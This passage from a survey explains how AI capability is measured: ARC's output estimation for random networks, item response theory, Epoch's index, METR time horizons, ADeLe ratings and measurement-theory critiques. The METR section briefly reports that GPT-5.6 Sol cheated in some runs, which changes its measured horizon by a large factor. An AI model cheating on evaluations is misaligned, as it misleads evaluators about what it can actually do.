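ARC's strongest result so far is for untrained networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, study multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which consist of fully connected layers, with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Their method estimates a network's average output without running it on any inputs. It calculates how the distribution of values changes from layer to layer, tracking averages, then correlations between pairs of units, then relations among larger groups. For a single ReLU unit with a standard normal input, a formula gives the average output, 0.399. Sampling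 would need about 21,000 runs to get within 1% of it.

For wide networks of fixed depth and sufficiently small errors, the method provably matches sampling's accuracy with about 1/n as many operations, where n is the width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU and other common ones. At width 256, the method beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, its most detailed version did worse than sampling.

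Using as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, the method also estimated the probabilities of rare events, around two in a million, with an error below 30%. That many samples would almost never include such an event. But the theorem gives the average error over random weights, so it doesn't bound the error for any single network. It also doesn't apply to trained networks, because training gives the weights structure that the method ignores.

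Trained networks have been hard to analyze even at tiny sizes. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights that perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. For a network with 10 weights that takes two numbers as input, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000 from the weights, which closely matches tests. The largest network that ARC believes it more or less understands has 32 weights.

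The next network that ARC studied in depth has 432 weights, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC found that some of its 16 hidden units keep track of the largest number so far, or of the largest apart from one recent input. Using this finding, ARC built by hand a network with 22 hidden units that is right 99% of the time. But most of the original network's other units are densely connected, and ARC could not use its partial understanding to estimate the accuracy as well as sampling does. It has made this an open challenge. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk on these networks at the end of August, Hilton (2026) still described matching sampling as surprisingly difficult.

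## Statistical capability scales built from benchmarks

Comparisons of large language models still start from test results because nobody can yet calculate what a model can do from its weights alone. Single benchmarks saturate too quickly to track progress for long, so researchers combine many tests into one scale, mostly with methods from psychometrics, the measurement of mental abilities. These scales assume a particular relationship between ability, difficulty and success, but they require no theory of how a model works or what makes a task hard to compute.

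### Item response theory

Item response theory estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of items on one scale, whereas an ordinary score counts every question equally. In the simplest version, the odds that a test-taker of strength S succeeds on an item of resistance B are S to B. The probability of success is then S / (S + B), so a test-taker of strength 3 has a three in four chance of succeeding on an item of resistance 1.

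Psychometricians usually work with logarithms, writing θ = ln S for ability and b = ln B for difficulty. The odds become e^(θ − b), and the probability becomes

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))) = σ(θ − b),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. Some items separate strong test-takers from weak ones more sharply than others, so the full model raises the odds to a power a, the item's slope:

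P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)).

One more unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7 on an item with slope 1 and by about 7.4 on an item with slope 2.

Suppose two models each answer two of three items correctly.

| Item | Difficulty b | Slope a | Model X | Model Y | X's estimated chance | Y's estimated chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | right | right | 85% | 92% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | right | wrong | 43% | 62% |
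| 3 | 2 | 2 | wrong | right | 36% | 73% |

A model's estimated ability is the θ that makes its answers most probable, about 1.7 for X and 2.5 for Y. Both scored two out of three, but Y ranks higher because item 3 has the steeper slope, so a correct answer to it is stronger evidence of ability. In practice, three answers would be far too few, and psychometricians also have to estimate the slopes and difficulties from many test-takers' results.

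In a real example from *Position*, a small Qwen model was equally accurate on two tasks but got a lower ability estimate on the one with easier questions.

The model assumes that one number describes ability and that, among test-takers of equal ability, success on one item is unrelated to success on another. The certification method by Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues relaxes the first assumption by giving each AI model a short list of numbers.

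### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses this approach to join benchmarks that few models have in common. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind its index. They treat each benchmark as a single item and fit

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)),

where C_m is the capability of model m, D_b the difficulty of benchmark b and α_b its slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

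Suppose every slope is 1 and an easy benchmark has difficulty 0. Model P scores 88% on it, which puts P at 2. P also scores 27% on a medium benchmark, so that benchmark has difficulty 3. Model R scores 73% on the medium benchmark and 27% on a hard one, so R is at 4 and the hard benchmark at 5. Model Q scores 73% on the hard benchmark, which puts Q at 6. P and Q are four units apart, although they were never tested on the same benchmark.

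Ho and colleagues jointly estimated the capabilities of 179 models and the difficulties and slopes of 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. The scores don't determine a unique scale, because adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes. So they set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, and takes each model's best score on a benchmark across settings.

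The fit is fairly good where there is enough data. It explains on average 81% of the variation in scores for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% for those with more than 25. The exceptions suggest that one number does not fully capture a model's abilities. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues see this as weak evidence that the companies optimise for different skills.

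GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale, OpenAI's o1 2.28 and GPT-5 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). Ho and colleagues also found that progress sped up in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This 1.95-fold increase is just below the factor of two they had set as the threshold for an acceleration. Their method is also prone to false alarms, detecting an acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulated histories that had none.

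The scale depends on which benchmarks go into it. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight, even though the questions stay the same. The newest benchmarks probably look harder than they are, because hardly any model has scored well on them yet. Since the method uses average scores, errors in the benchmarks' answer keys also affect the scale.

### Time horizons

A capability of 2.65 means little on its own. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do by themselves, gives its scale a unit that everyone knows, which is time. Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure in 2025. People with the relevant skills carry out a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records or estimates how long each task takes them. An AI system then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits the curve

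P(success) = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)),

where t is the time a person needs, β is the steepness of the curve and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. This is the item response model with human time as the measure of difficulty. Since METR knows t in advance, it only has to estimate h and β.

If a system has a horizon of four hours and β is 0.6, it succeeds on 77% of one-hour tasks and 35% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is about 48 minutes. Task length is the time people take, and the system itself may finish in minutes.

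*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) contrasts time horizons, which are easier to interpret, with Epoch's index, which can draw on many more benchmarks because it doesn't need human completion times. Several critics doubt that time horizons mean much outside software.

By 2026 METR's tasks could no longer reliably measure the best systems. In May, METR warned on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours.

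In June, METR published three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. They differ only in how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. Counting those runs as failures gives the lowest value, and counting them as successes gives the highest, which is at least 24 times as long. Ho and colleagues estimate that horizons double about every four months, so the choice of scoring rule changes the result by the equivalent of about a year and a half of progress. METR does not consider the figures robust.

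Small changes in the success rate on the longest tasks have large effects on the horizon here because the 50% point lies beyond those tasks. Suppose those tasks take 16 hours and β is 0.3. If the fitted curve passes through 60% at 16 hours, it reaches 50% at 41 hours. If it passes through 70% instead, it reaches 50% at 113 hours, so the horizon nearly triples.

### Rating what each question demands

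Epoch's index infers a benchmark's difficulty from how well models do on it, so adding new models can change the estimated difficulty of old benchmarks. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by rating the difficulty of each question directly. Co-author José Hernández-Orallo also built the C-test, which measured difficulty by program length.

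The ADeLe (annotated demand levels) scales have 18 dimensions. Eleven are general abilities, such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds. Five are areas of knowledge. The other two are how unusual a question is and how much work it contains, called its volume. Ten easy additions that must all be right have a higher volume than one, but they need no more arithmetical skill. The volume scale therefore separates the amount of work from the skill required, which Tower of Hanoi tests mix together. A nineteenth rating records how hard it is to guess the answer.

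A written rubric defines levels 0 to 5+ for each dimension and gives example questions. Zhou and colleagues aimed for each level to be solvable by about a tenth as many people as the level below, so roughly one person in 100 should be able to solve a level 3 question and one in 10,000 a level 5 question. They describe this as a rule of thumb and have not yet calibrated it against large groups of people.

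GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check its ratings, five authors rated samples by hand and settled their larger disagreements through discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good.

Zhou and colleagues build a model's profile one dimension at a time. To measure logical reasoning at level 3, they use only questions whose other demands are no higher than 3, so that a lack of chemistry knowledge, for example, is less likely to look like bad reasoning. They calculate the model's success rate at each level and fit a logistic curve. The model's ability is the area under the curve, which corresponds to the level at which it succeeds half the time.

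An ability score above 5 is an extrapolation, since the levels stop there. Zhou and colleagues also force the curve towards zero at level 20 and give that artificial point half the total weight in the fit. They acknowledge that the collection has very few good questions at the top level, a shortage that matters more as models improve.

The profiles can explain results that look contradictory, such as very different scores on two benchmarks presented as tests of mathematical reasoning. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 has abilities above 4 in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning. It scored 90.5% on GSM8K, whose typical questions demand levels 2, 1 and 0 in these dimensions, and 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH, where the demands are around 4 and sometimes 5. None of the 20 benchmarks in the collection measured all the abilities it is supposed to measure and no others.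 MedCalcBench, for instance, is supposed to test medical calculation, but its questions vary mainly in how much attention it takes to find the right details.

### Predicting success on new tasks

None of the formal tests in earlier sections came with good evidence that scores predict performance elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues tested whether their ratings could predict performance. For each of 15 language models, they trained a random forest, a large set of decision trees whose outputs are combined, to predict from the 19 ratings whether the model would answer a question correctly. They compared the forest with two predictors that used the question's text, one of them a fine-tuned LLaMA model.

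They measured how often a predictor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5, as does predicting the model's average score for every question. On new questions from familiar tasks, the ratings scored 0.84, about the same as LLaMA. On tasks left out of the training data, the ratings scored 0.81 and LLaMA 0.79. On entirely new benchmarks, the ratings fell to 0.75, and the other two predictors fell much more. On average, the predicted probabilities were off by about four percentage points on new benchmarks and by one point on familiar tasks.

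The predictions are useful, but a predictor that wrongly ranks a quarter of such pairs is a weak basis for approving a particular use. Each forest also needs thousands of the model's earlier answers as training data. The 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody knows how well the method works for systems that exceed the top level.

GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models, and its success was the easiest to predict. This was also true when using the two text-based predictors, and ratings by DeepSeek-V3 worked about as well as GPT-4o's. Both results are evidence against the idea that GPT-4o rated questions by how hard it found them. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) argues that the circularity is limited because a model rating questions only applies a rubric written by human experts.

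Prunty and colleagues applied the rubric method to jobs, using their own set of 18 abilities, such as working memory. They profiled six AI systems and asked 410 employees how important each ability was for their work, but not what level of it the work required. The results can therefore suggest which systems to try first for a job, but not whether any is good enough to do it.

### Do the scales have a unit?

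Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, sorts AI measurements into the four standard types of scale, which differ in how we can change the numbers without losing information.

| Scale | Allowed change | What the numbers show | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | any relabelling | same or different | type of architecture |
| Ordinal | any increasing function | order | rank on a leaderboard |
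| Interval | multiply by a positive number, then add any number | order and relative size of gaps | a hypothetical item response score |
| Ratio | multiply by a positive number | all of these, and ratios | energy used in training |

Celsius is an interval scale. The step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10 because the scale has no true zero. Epoch's index has no true zero either, so the ratio between two models' scores depends on the scale used. GPT-5 scores 1.15 times as high as Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the published index, but between 1.3 and 1.5 times as high on Ho and colleagues' original scale, depending on the version of Claude.

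Critics argue that no capability measure so far is even an interval scale. We can write the item response model with the ability θ or with the strength S = e^θ. If three AI models have abilities of 1, 2 and 3, the gaps between them are equal, but their strengths are 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, so the second gap is 2.7 times the first. Both versions predict exactly the same test results, so no result can show which one measures ability in equal steps.

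Epoch's index and METR's time horizon differ in just this way, because a time horizon is a strength and the index is close to its logarithm. Ho and colleagues convert one into the other with

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58).

By this formula, GPT-4 has a horizon of about 4 minutes, o1 of 46 minutes and GPT-5 of 181 minutes. On the capability scale, o1 is about two thirds of the way from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but in minutes it is only a quarter of the way, so progress that looks steady on the scale appears to accelerate sharply in minutes.

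Hours have a true zero, and eight hours are twice four. But they measure the length of tasks, and capability need not grow in proportion to that length. If it did, a routine new version that doubled the time horizon would add as much capability as all earlier progress combined. The time people need may also rise exponentially as tasks get harder for them, in which case part of the steep growth in time horizons comes from how people slow down on hard tasks.

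Benchmarks also change along with the models, because their makers aim for tests that separate the current best systems. From 2024, many new benchmarks tested mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, just as developers began training models to reason. If the new tests suited the new models especially well, the acceleration that Ho and colleagues found could partly reflect the changing mix of tests. The fitted model separates faster progress from a changing mix only by assuming that every benchmark's scores follow the same S-shaped curve, apart from shifting and stretching. *Position* mentions Mokken scaling, which doesn't assume a particular curve but can only rank the models.

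Even a perfect unit of performance on mathematics questions would not be a unit of mathematical ability, because someone with twice the odds of answering an exam question correctly need not be twice as good a mathematician.

### Replies to the missing-unit argument

Defenders reply that the measures agree. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and Ho and colleagues' capability estimates explain 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, compared with 62% for the typical single benchmark. This agreement is good evidence that the scales put models in a sensible order, but it can't establish a unit. It relates one scale to the logarithm of the other and doesn't show which of the two measures capability in equal steps.

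Many decisions also require only a ranking. We can choose the better of two models, or check whether a system has reached a danger threshold, without knowing how large the gaps are. Claims that progress is accelerating, or that AI is halfway to some goal, require a scale with equal units. However, some scales are clearly closer to linear in capability than others, and few people would accept the index raised to the 250th power as an equally good measure.

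Zhou and colleagues make the strongest claim for their ADeLe scales, which they designed as ratio scales, so that a question at level 6 demands twice as much as one at level 3. But by their rule of ten, the level 6 question would be about 1,000 times as selective, and the data don't show that "twice" is the better description. The successful predictions support the order of the levels but not their spacing, because the forest's decision trees only test whether a rating is above some cut-off. Replacing the levels 0 to 5 with any other rising numbers would leave the predictions unchanged.

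Economic measures such as revenue have a unit, but they also depend on prices, competition and how fast customers adopt a product. Some hope that the measurement of capability will develop the way the measurement of temperature did. Early thermometers disagreed because their liquids expanded unevenly, but physicists later found a theory that defines temperature independently of any liquid.

The mathematical measures in earlier sections haven't provided such a theory. Universal intelligence depends on the reference machine, much as Epoch's index depends on its mix of benchmarks. Circuit size has a unit but may not describe how a trained model works. A failure rate has a true zero and a clear unit, but it applies only to one stated distribution of tasks. Statistical scales extend beyond a single distribution by assuming smooth curves and stable abilities, so they offer no guarantee for a model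 that doesn't fit those assumptions.

### Proposals for a theory of measurement

Perrier proposes that researchers start by defining a relation such as "at least as capable as" between systems on a set of tasks, then check whether it obeys certain rules. For example, if system A is at least as capable as B, and B as C, then A must be at least as capable as C. Mathematicians have proved which rules are enough for an ordinal, interval or ratio scale to exist. If A beats B on some tasks and loses on others, there may be no single scale.

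Additive conjoint measurement, one of the tools Perrier suggests, can test for an interval scale using only the order of results. Suppose model A does at least as well on task x as model B does on task y, and B does at least as well on task z as model C does on task x. If success depends only on ability minus difficulty, then A must do at least as well on z as C does on y. Researchers could check many such combinations in real results. Items with different slopes can break the rule. In the three-item example, model X has a better chance on item 2 than on item 3, and model Y has a better chance on item 3, so which item is easier depends on the model. Even if every combination passed, the results wouldn't settle the choice between θ and S, because dividing strength by resistance satisfies the same rule.

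Perrier's paper is an outline and doesn't run such tests on AI systems. It also points out that measurement normally assumes the property stays constant long enough to measure it, but developers keep changing their systems.

*Position* argues that testers should state which theory of capability underlies their scores. It compares four such theories on seven small open models and eight tasks. The first, a plain average, treats each score as true ability plus random error. The second, item response theory, adds a difficulty and a slope for each question. The third and fourth list the skills that each task requires, and the fourth also lets skills depend on each other. From the same answers, the fourth theory gave the models much higher scores for social reasoning than the third did. It included world knowledge as an extra skill and attributed some of the failures to that.

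All four theories come from the study of people, whose mistakes they treat as random. A language model's mistakes often depend systematically on wording, settings and earlier conversation, so averaging over more questions written in the same style won't cancel them out. The experiments therefore used several rewordings of each question.

Their "evaluation card" asks testers to answer four questions:

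- What should a higher score mean?
- Do the tasks share an underlying structure, such as a set of skills?
- Which sources of variation did the testers average over, and which did they hold fixed?
- Do the conclusions survive under another plausible theory?

*Position* argues that the unstated assumptions behind benchmarks start to matter once people use the scores for broader claims about progress or safety. It accepts benchmarks as quick engineering tools, which some developers would say need no theory.
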